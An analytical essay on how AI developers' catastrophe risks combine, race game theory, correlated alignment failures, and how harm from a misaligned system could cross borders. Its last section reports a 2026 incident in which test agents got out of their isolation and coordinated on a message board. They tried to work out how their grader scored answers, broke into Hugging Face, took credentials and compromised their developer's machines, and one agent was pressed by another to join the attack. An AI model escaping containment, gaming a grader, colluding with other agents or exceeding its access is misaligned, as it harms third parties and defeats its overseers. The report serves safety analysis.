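If Cedar has a 99% chance of ruining the world, Alder's precautions hardly matter, because they can make a difference only in the 1% of cases in which Cedar doesn't ruin it. People who think that any careless developer of very capable AI is nearly sure to lose control of it should therefore reason roughly as if the weakest-link rule held, but people who put the risk at 5% or 20% should not.

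The case for helping Cedar first is still strong, but it rests mostly on how much risk there is to remove at Cedar and what removing it costs. Halving Cedar's risk lowers the joint risk by 9.7 points, while halving Alder's lowers it by 0.4. If halving costs the same at both companies, money spent at Cedar therefore lowers the joint risk about 25 times as much. If the companies differ in what it costs to cut their own risk by one point, an outsider should prefer Cedar as long as its cost is less than about 1.24 times Alder's.

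Risk may well be easier to remove at Cedar, because a careless company has usually skipped precautions that others worked out long ago, while Alder has already taken the easy ones. But outsiders may find it harder to remove risk at Cedar, since they have to persuade a company that may be secretive, hostile or abroad, and then find out whether it did what it promised. At Alder, though, they can remove at most one point of risk.

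Cedar accounts for most of the common risk in this example, but not all of it. Without Cedar, the other two developers would have a joint risk of only 3%.

### Careless developers with weak models, and careful ones in large numbers

In the example, all three companies had similar systems, so their risks differed only because some were more careful than others. In practice, the least careful developer may be a small firm whose models are too weak to escape control. Suppose a fourth company, Dogwood, takes no precautions but has a risk of only 0.1% because its models can't do much. Adding it to the other three raises the joint risk from 22.4% to 22.5%. Dogwood is the least careful developer but also the least dangerous, so money spent on making it careful would be almost wasted for now.

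That could change quickly if Dogwood catches up. With a risk of 30%, it would raise the joint risk to 46%. Gan assumes that danger rises steeply with capability. In the main scenario, three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the capability range, which a lab at full speed covers in the last three months of an 18-month period. However, safety knowledge also accumulates in the model and makes every later level of capability less dangerous. A company that arrives late could therefore face a better-understood problem, if it learns and applies what the leaders learned. Anyone trying to raise the lowest level of care should consider the risk a developer is likely to pose when its systems become dangerous, which its carelessness today may not reflect.

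Large numbers of careful developers cause the opposite problem. Twenty-two companies, each as careful as Alder, run a joint risk of 19.8% if their failures are independent, which is about the same as Cedar's risk alone. A strict minimum rule would put the joint risk at 1%, a severe underestimate. Under the product rule, extra members add risk even if they are all identical, whereas in Varian's weakest-link model they reduce reliability only if they differ.

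None of the 22 companies in this group is the weakest link. Halving the risk at one of them lowers the joint risk by only 0.4 percentage points, while a standard that halves it at all of them lowers the joint risk to 10.4%. Gan finds something similar when each lab has a fixed hazard of its own. Each lab may slow down as competitors join, but the total risk still rises with every added lab in the calibrated cases, which run from one lab to five.

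### When developers fail for the same reasons

So far the failures have been independent. Suppose instead that all three companies use the same alignment method, and that their versions differ only in how difficult a situation they can handle. The difficulty depends on a fact that nobody knows yet, such as how readily very capable systems learn to deceive their trainers. Cedar's version fails in the most difficult 20% of cases, Birch's in the most difficult 2% and Alder's in the most difficult 1%. Alder and Birch now never fail unless Cedar fails too, so the joint risk is exactly 20%, and further care at Alder would not reduce it. As in Hirshleifer's flood example, overall safety is the strict minimum, the level set by the least careful company.

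The weakest-link rule thus applies when all developers face one common test, and the product rule applies when each faces a separate one. Most real cases probably lie in between. If 70% of Alder's failures would occur when Cedar also fails, a one-point change in Alder's risk changes the joint risk by at most 0.3 points, compared with 0.784 points if their failures were independent.

There is some evidence that AI systems from different companies go wrong in the same ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models,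 even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Developers can also copy flaws directly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that exploitable defects can spread this way from a large model to every model trained on its outputs. Its examples include versions of Qwen and Llama that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on outputs from its R1 model.

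These findings concern wrong answers on tests, and loss of control involves more than that. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the correlation's apparent strength also depends on what one would expect from independent models. If a question has one very tempting wrong answer, two models with nothing else in common may both choose it. The evidence is good enough to reject full independence but is little help in estimating how often two developers would lose control for the same reason.

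If each company's own risk stays the same, correlation between their failures makes a disaster less likely, because the failures happen together in fewer cases. The chance that at least one of the 22 careful companies fails is 19.8% if they fail independently, but only 1% if they always fail together.

Inside a single company, the weakest-link effect is reversed, because developers protect a system with several layers of safeguards and a disaster happens only if all of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the arithmetic for ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the methods add no protection.

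To see which of these is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai checked seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI system, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger system. These three share five weaknesses. All of them could fail if a system learned early to fake good behaviour, if judging an answer was about as hard as producing it, if narrow training made a system misbehave broadly, or if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations. Advances in capabilities could also defeat all three, by going too far for human raters to judge or by coming too suddenly for the other two methods to keep up. Dung and Mai based these judgements on argument and call them exploratory, so their results don't show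 how likely each failure is. But if they are right, a company that combines all three methods has much less protection than it seems to, and its own risk is higher than it would be if the methods failed independently.

### Could one well-aligned system protect everyone?

A careful developer's AI system might also protect against other developers' systems. It could find the holes in other people's computer networks before a misaligned system used them, notice when such a system was copying itself, or help to shut it down. In *The economics of human extinction*, a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh models the risk of extinction as depending on two stocks, dangerous capability, which raises the risk, and defensive capacity, which lowers it. If defence works well enough, a strong contribution from one developer can make up for a weak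 one from another. Safety then depends less on the weakest contribution and more on the strongest, as in a best-shot public good.

Suppose Alder's system, as long as it stays aligned, has a 50% chance of stopping a disaster that starts at Birch or Cedar. The joint risk then falls from 22.4% to 11.7%, slightly lower than it would be if Cedar halved its own risk. If the defence works 90% of the time, the joint risk is 3.1%. A perfect defence would reduce it to 1%, which is the risk of a failure at Alder itself.

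Correlated failures greatly increase the joint risk. Alder's defence worked nine times in ten, but if the flaw that caused the disaster also disables it half of the time, the joint risk rises to 12.8%, about four times as much as before. AI systems may also be poor at spotting faults in systems that resemble them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on using AI to write, protect and test software, cites research in which models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. It also describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than independence would predict. A majority vote among five programs captured less than half of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across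 Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that similar AI agents may oversee one another badly.

A defending system also needs permission to act on computers its developer does not own, some of them in other countries. It has to detect the danger in time, and it probably has to be about as capable as the system it is defending against. That last condition gives careful developers a reason to stay ahead in capability. If Fudenberg and Koh are right that the danger comes from how far the leader is ahead of the safety threshold, then staying ahead to build a defender adds to the risk it is supposed to reduce.

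Leigh's two stocks also don't capture an asymmetry between attack and defence. The defence protects everyone only if it works every time, because a misaligned system has to get through only once. If Cedar's systems escaped control five times and the defence had a 90% chance of stopping each escape, it would stop all five only 59% of the time. Defence by aligned systems can soften the product rule, but it would have to be extremely dependable before the world could safely ignore its least careful developer.

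### Finding a method and getting others to use it

Leigh's most general argument for helping is that every country benefits if one country does more to reduce the risk of extinction. Whether this holds for any developer's safety effort depends on how the developers' risks combine. Under the product rule it does, because reducing any developer's risk lowers the joint risk. Under a strict minimum, only the least careful developer's effort helps. If only the race winner matters, a developer's effort counts in proportion to its chance of winning.

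Even if the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone, a more careful one can help by finding safety methods that others can use. Some safety effort, such as an extra month of testing before a release, helps only the developer that makes it. But if Cedar adopts a method that Alder found, Alder's work has raised the lowest level of care.

Alignment research is therefore best treated as a good with two stages, discovery and adoption. Discovery is close to best shot because one team's success is enough, but not quite, since several attempts have a better chance than one. If three teams each independently have a 30% chance of finding a method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%. Adoption is weakest link if the developers face a common test, and follows the product rule if they don't. Blomquist and colleagues come close to making this distinction when they recommend concentrating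 resources on the hardest technical problems while making sure that solutions can spread worldwide.

Suppose Alder discovers a method that halves the risk of any company using it. The table shows the joint risk as the method spreads.

| Who uses the method | Joint risk under the product rule | Joint risk under a strict minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 20% |
| Alder | 22.0% | 20% |
| Alder and Birch | 21.2% | 20% |
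| Alder, Birch and Cedar | 11.3% | 10% |

Under the product rule, the discovery is worth 28 times as much when all three companies use it as when Alder keeps it to itself, and about nine tenths of the benefit comes from Cedar using it. Funding research at the most careful developer can be an excellent way to reduce the risk from the least careful one, but only if the least careful one adopts the resulting method.

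Companies that exchange safety techniques can also avoid duplicating research and raise the minimum level of safety among them, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The paper's early example of cooperation is from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models.

Whether an alignment method spreads depends greatly on the burden it places on developers. Researchers call this burden, which includes any loss of performance, the safety tax or alignment tax. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) argues that the tax has to be low because a huge variety of developers would have to adopt alignment methods. Unfortunately, the three low-tax methods that Dung and Mai examined share many weaknesses. Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not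 pursue goals of its own, would avoid most of those weaknesses. But Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, and doubt that private companies would accept the loss. They see more promise in combining two methods with a moderate tax, because each addresses most of the other's weaknesses. One is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and the other changes a model's internal representations directly. Nobody yet knows whether the two work well together.

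Even a cheap method that everyone adopts may bring less safety than the table suggests, because developers can use the extra protection to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the joint risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%.

Companies that invest in safety can fall behind those that don't. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. Several leading developers have nevertheless adopted common safety measures voluntarily, but there is little evidence so far of how well these work in the long run.

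## Will rivals who share the risk be careful?

On Hirshleifer's island, a landowner who neglects the dike gets flooded along with everyone else, so nobody gains by building less than the others. A strict loss of control would likewise ruin the company that caused it. But an AI company that cuts corners may improve its chance of beating its competitors, an advantage a landowner never gets from a low dike. The shared risk may therefore not be enough to make companies careful, so outsiders may still have something to add.

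Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar are competing for a winner-take-all market worth $900 billion. If all three test their systems thoroughly, there is no danger, and each has a one-in-three chance of winning, worth $300 billion on average. A company that skips the tests doubles its odds against any company that runs them, but creates a 10% risk of a disaster that ruins everyone.

If only Alder skips the tests, its chance of winning rises to 50%. Even after allowing for the risk of disaster, its expected winnings rise from $300 billion to $405 billion, while Birch's and Cedar's each fall by $97.5 billion. Birch and Cedar have the same incentive, so all three skip the tests. No company then has an advantage, the combined risk of disaster is 27%, and each company's expected winnings are $219 billion, compared with $300 billion if all three test. Alder can't fix this by going back to testing alone,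 because its expected winnings would fall further, to $146 billion.

Alder's shortcut hurts its rivals in two ways. It puts the whole $900 billion at risk, and Alder would bear only part of that loss. It also shifts some of the rivals' chance of winning to Alder. Without this shift, the shortcut would cost Alder $30 billion, and Alder would keep testing.

The example counts only money, but the people who run Alder presumably also want to stay alive. If they valued survival itself at more than $1,050 billion, Alder would test its systems whatever the others did. Much of the disagreement between models of AI races comes from different assumptions about how much worse ruin is than losing the race.

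### A race in which losing can be as bad as ruin

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave the first formal account of such a race. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Under the model's race-winner rule, the world's chance of avoiding a disaster equals that team's safety level.

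A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. A disaster leaves every team with 0, so it hits all teams equally, as Bova and colleagues point out. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0.4, a rival's safe victory is 40% as bad as a disaster, and at an enmity of 1 it is just as bad.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is 0.2 units ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − 0.2. Winning that way is worth almost s − 0.2 to the runner-up, and staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is the level of enmity. The runner-up therefore stays behind if s is at most 0.2/e, and the leader chooses that level. With an enmity of 0.2, the leader chooses full safety. With an enmity of 0.4, it chooses 0.5, which means a 50% risk of disaster,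 and with an enmity of 1 the risk is 80%.

At an enmity of 1, the shared disaster doesn't deter the runner-up, because a team that expects to lose the race would be no worse off in a disaster. The leader would like to be careful but has to stay ahead of a rival that would accept almost any risk.

The average risk also depends on the number of teams. The formula that Bova and colleagues give for this model yields the following risks when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

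| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |

With more teams, the runner-up is usually closer behind, so the leader can't be as careful without risking the lead. According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, the danger grows most when risk-taking matters more than skill.

These results depend on the model's assumption that no disaster, not even extinction, is worse than losing to the most hated rival. Some military planners may see it that way, but most people would rather live in a world where a foreign company dominates the AI market than die.

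### How much worse is ruin than losing?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant work, or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15% risk of losing control. A safe victory is worth 1, and losing control is a loss of C for both states, where C can be far more than 1. The model has four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds, depending on C and on how far apart the states are.

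- In "Safe Harmony", ruin would be so costly that both states pause.
- In "Trust", each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- In "Preemption", both race, because each fears the other's victory more than it fears the disaster.
- In "Subversion", the leading state pauses, and the state behind it races to overtake.

Their formulas show how large C has to be. For two equally capable states, the boundaries are as follows.

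| Conditions | Both can settle on a pause if C is above | Each pauses whatever the other does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, and capability largely decides who wins | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, and luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the value, and capability largely decides | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A government that expected a loss of control to kill its whole population would surely estimate C at far above 8.9, and would therefore pause without any treaty. A government that expected something closer to a severe industrial accident might estimate C at below 1.6, in which case it would race.

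An unequal race can be dangerous at intermediate values of C. Suppose the leading state would win 90% of the time if both behaved alike, and capability largely decides the outcome. The state behind can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33% by racing while the leader pauses. For any C between about 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the other state races, although both would suffer equally from a disaster.

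Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes since 2023. These are evidence of concern, but a government can pay for a safety institute without giving up any of its lead. The 15% is also an assumption, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The model has only one round, and the race ends when one state succeeds, so a loser can't go on to build a dangerous system of its own.

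Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion, that the size of the disaster makes no difference to whether players race. Two players can each deploy a very capable system first. Let V be the value of the system if it is aligned, π the probability that it is, I the cost of deploying it and D the damage to each player if it is misaligned. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

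Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Letting the other deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so a player is better off deploying first whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being aligned, deployment costs $100 billion and a disaster would cost each player $1,000 billion. Deploying first is better than following if the system is worth more than $125 billion, but deploying is profitable on average only if the system is worth more than $375 billion. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", because players there rush to deploy a system they expect to lose money on. A worse disaster makes this region larger. If the disaster were ten times as costly, the lower limit would stay at $125 billion and the upper one would rise to $2,625 billion.

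The algebra is right, but the conclusion holds only if the rival will deploy just as soon and just as dangerously whether or not the other side waits, so that waiting does not make either side safer. Tan notes that in a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a side that holds its fire may survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. Tan is describing a race that is already under way, and contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if misalignment would be harmful enough.

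The cancellation also requires that only one system can cause the disaster. Under the product rule, if each of two systems has a 20% chance of ruining the world, deploying both instead of one raises the risk from 20% to 36%. A player who holds back avoids 16 percentage points of risk even if the rival goes ahead, so the size of the disaster matters again.

Tan's model also shows how concern about safety can speed up a race. If a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and the rival's has only 70%, deploying first seems to cut the risk of misalignment by ten percentage points. If a misaligned system would cause $1,000 billion in damage, that reduction is worth $100 billion, enough to cover the cost of deployment. The player would deploy even if the system had no commercial value. Both players can believe their own system is the safer one, though at least one of them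 must be wrong.

### Watching a rival and slowing down

In all these models, each player chooses only once, but real companies can see some of what their competitors do and change their pace. In September 2026, after the head of Anthropic called for companies to slow down, Fudenberg and Koh asked when two firms would do so without a government forcing them.

The firms can change speed at any time. The model's safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm moving at full speed. As long as either firm is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which they slow down to stay level with the threshold. Which of these can last depends on the hazard that racing creates.

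- At a low hazard, only racing is an equilibrium. Both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they would not want to pace even if each trusted the other.
- At a middling hazard, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- At a high hazard, only pacing remains, because a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

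Let g be the speed of the safety threshold as a fraction of full speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The middling range of hazards then runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, a width of (1 − g)β. In this range, two firms that would both prefer to pace can get stuck in a race. The range exists because each firm's progress lowers the other's profit, and it widens as that effect grows.

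In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. By their formulas, two tied firms would each earn 16% more if both paced than if both raced. But a firm slightly ahead that slowed down while its rival kept racing would earn 1.5% less than if it raced too. Neither firm wants to slow down first, much like the Texas students who all preferred the highest effort but ended up at the lowest.

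Rivals who share a danger can therefore be careful, provided the danger is large enough compared with the profit from speed. The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about everyone else's losses. But if the firms start far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up would take so long that the leader races forever, even at hazards where it would have paced had they not started so far above it.

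Secrecy also makes pacing harder. Suppose companies keep new systems hidden for six months before releasing them, and the safety threshold rises at half of full speed. A firm that secretly speeds up can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. When the hazard is low, pacing can't last. When the hazard is moderate, pacing lasts only if the delay before release is short enough, and when the hazard is high, it can last however long the delay is.

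In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams that know more about one another can be more dangerous. These teams choose only once, so they can use the information to work out how much safety to give up, but not to respond when a rival speeds up, as firms that interact repeatedly can.

Fudenberg and Koh prove their results for a range of conditions instead of fitting the model to data. Nobody has measured the hazard or the two boundaries, so we can't use the model to determine which of the three cases the AI industry is in.

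### How much of the race comes from the prize?

Gan presents a quantitative model of a race between three labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but it delays the rewards and lowers the lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

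The model measures a lab's impatience by how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard for the lab to accept it. If one rule slowed all the labs together, a 0.25% reduction would make up for the lost time. A lab that slows down alone protects all three but bears the whole loss from its own delay, so it needs three times as much, 0.75%. The contest for the prize raises the requirement to 8.3%.

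| How the labs choose their speed | Reduction in hazard needed per month of delay | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the takeoff | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Separately, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Separately, with the prize, but counting all the harm their own speed does | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
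| Separately, with the prize, and counting only their own share of the harm | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

Both the prize and the labs' failure to count the full harm they do drive the race. Removing the prize first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%. Making the labs count the full harm first cuts it to 33%, and removing the prize then cuts it by another 27 points. The two causes reinforce each other because a lab that ignores two thirds of the harm it does is three times as responsive to any reward for speed, including the prize. Averaged over the two orders of removing the causes, the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. If racing carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the prize's share would fall to 44%.

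One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two cut their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The joint risk then falls only to 57%, compared with 6% under the common rule. In principle, the labs would also slow to that pace if they published every discovery about capabilities immediately, since none could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also help foreign competitors, which the model excludes.

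These figures depend heavily on guesses. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would use half their computing power on capabilities, then set the contest's sensitivity to speed to produce that result. The model therefore shows how much speed would have to matter for companies to knowingly race into a 75% risk of disaster, not whether they would do so. A one-year head start would have to give a lab 2.5 times a rival's odds of winning the prize. If the contest were half as sensitive to speed, the labs would use about 8% of their computing power on capabilities, and the risk would be 49%.

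The labs in the model care only about their commercial value. People who run such companies also have personal reasons to avoid a catastrophe, so the model may overstate how fast they would go. The finding that one lab's restraint is worth much less than a common limit is more reliable than the exact figures, because it follows from the other labs being free to race.

### A careful leader and a careless follower

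A country that slows its own companies may still face danger from abroad. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the same takeoff model to two countries. The follower starts six months behind and builds up safety knowledge half as fast as the leader. At first, about 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. These ideas run out as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops.

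The table splits the joint risk by which country's system causes the disaster. The first three columns of figures apply if the danger ends for both countries as soon as one completes the takeoff, perhaps because its AI system can defend everyone. The last column applies if each country's danger continues until it completes its own takeoff. Some figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Joint risk | From the leader | From the follower | Joint risk if the first arrival protects nobody else |
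|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months to do safety research, then races | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of its computing power on capabilities and 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Spends 0.85% on capabilities and 25% on safety | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |

When both countries race, most of the risk comes from the leader, even though it is more careful. It reaches the dangerous capabilities first and finishes before the follower has spent long at that level. The follower becomes the main source of risk only when the leader goes slowly throughout. If the leader cuts its spending on capabilities from 5% to 0.85%, its contribution to the risk falls by 7 percentage points, but the follower's rises by 33. The leader's takeoff then lasts 47 months, which gives its less careful rival time to catch up.

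How a country slows down can therefore matter as much as whether it does. A cap on the leader's monthly risk would lower the overall risk from 75% to 65% if there were no follower. With a racing follower, the cap raises the joint risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader mainly near the end and both countries then spend months close to the most dangerous level of capability.

The leader also benefits greatly if the follower knows more about safety. If the first arrival protects nobody else, the 12-month pause leaves a 94% risk. That risk would fall to 62% if the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader, and to 47% if the follower kept its slower programme but also adopted half of the leader's progress.

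If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk is 27%, hardly better than the 29% when only the leader pauses. But a joint pause can last longer. A leader that pauses alone is overtaken after 12 months, while a joint pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7%. That figure again assumes that the first country to arrive protects everyone. Without this protection, the risk is 79%.

Each country would be tempted to break such an agreement in secret. In Gan's main example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, racing is worth 1.0, and breaking the pause undetected is worth 3.2. A country that keeps pausing while the other advances gets 0.6. At the start, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating, because a country that is caught ends up in the race. But both countries keep adding computer chips during the pause, so the time the follower needs to catch up falls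 from 12 months to less than 6 after two years. Inspections then have to be faster and more expensive, and in the example the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Gan chose these payoffs and the cost of inspections for illustration, and no data support them.

When Gan replaces the example's milder risks with the scenario's 80% risk from racing, the leader would rather let a cheating follower go ahead than join such a deadly race. The follower knows this, so the threat to resume racing doesn't deter it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of joint safety research have made a race survivable enough. Roussel and colleagues' "Subversion" also arises because the leader is so afraid of disaster that a less fearful rival can take advantage of it, so a high shared risk is most useful when both sides fear it.

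### How people behave in a race

The models assume that companies and governments work out their best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behave by analysing the choices of 338 participants who played an AI race in pairs. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward by one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward by one and a half steps and brought a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending each round.

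Every unsafe choice increased a player's own risk of a setback at the end, though the setback applied only if they won or tied. A player who always chose the unsafe option faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher. They found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

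The opponent's behaviour mattered more. In the fullest statistical models, a player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were roughly 80% to 90% higher if the opponent had just chosen it. This fits the theory's intermediate cases, in which each side is as careful as it expects the other to be.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often overall. But once the researchers controlled for earlier choices, being ahead made players safer only if both had just played safe, and this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that being ahead made them slightly less safe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

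Most importantly, reckless winners in this experiment risked a setback only for themselves, so it is a poor test of whether people are careful when a disaster would ruin everyone. Selfish players might take even more risks if others bore part of the harm, while players who cared about their opponents might take fewer. The experiment does raise doubt about whether developers would be careful even if the damage fell mainly on whoever caused it. They would have strong reason to be, but so did the players who faced a 90% risk of a setback, and many of them chose speed.

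## How could harm from a misaligned system cross borders?

The argument's first premise is that a disaster at any company would ruin everyone. The examples so far have assumed this without support. For it to hold, the harm must spread from the builder state (the country whose developers made the AI system) to nearly every other country. A system that breaks into one company abroad causes harm across a border but leaves most of the world unharmed, so preventing that break-in is hardly a global public good.

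Harm could spread beyond the state that built the system by at least six routes, which differ in what they require and in how severe a loss of control they involve.

| Route | What must be true | Degree of loss of control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system acts over the internet | It can get into outside computers before anyone stops it | Deviation so far, bounded if it disables vital services | Real cases in 2026 |
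| Copies run on foreign computers | It obtains its own files, finds suitable machines abroad and stays on them | Bounded, or strict if nobody can ever remove the copies | Tests of the separate skills |
| Foreign firms and governments depend on it | The versions they use share the fault, and they have no substitute ready | Deviation or bounded | Inferred |
| Military escalation | Its actions or errors lead one state to strike another | Usually bounded | Inferred |
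| Economic disruption | Other countries trade with the builder state or lend to it | Bounded | Inferred |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Attempts to stop it and to recover fail everywhere | Strict | Inferred |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The strongest real-world evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran the models as agents, which work through a task in many steps, and gave each one an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

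Two members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 discovered a message board that other agents had improvised. Those agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. These totals are approximate because the investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and relied for much of the reading on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

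The agents were trying to pass a test in which each had to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out the hidden strings without doing the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating.

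OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions online. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked, because they already had the answers. The scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack gained them nothing. On either account, the agents weren't trying to harm Hugging Face or escape from OpenAI. They attacked an unrelated company because of a mistaken belief about a test.

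Some agents recognised that the attack was unauthorised and left. One hesitated, but carried on after another agent sent it a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The agents that refused could not protect Hugging Face while others were willing to continue, just as high dikes cannot protect an island if one dike is low.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. They took credentials, limited internal data and four private collections of code. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing service, and used an account at another, unnamed company to store files and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder tampered with its public models or data. The company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its credentials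 and hire outside investigators, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Agents also compromised OpenAI's own machines in a separate series of events. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model picked up keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. That day, agents gained full administrator access to a cluster of research computers, reached credentials for several internal services, and may have exposed a small part of the internal system to the internet. OpenAI says none of this affected customer data or its products.

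The incident was probably a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale. OpenAI reports significant costs and delays to its research, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Neither company gives a total, but the direct damage seems far below the $1.4 billion threshold for a bounded loss of control. But OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

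### A company's border or a country's?

The attack on Hugging Face crossed from one company to another, but the companies' accounts do not establish whether it harmed anyone in another country. Hugging Face is an American company with French founders and an office in Paris. OpenAI reports that agents collected credentials from its machines in four regions, but does not say which countries those regions are in. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached any partner or customer data.

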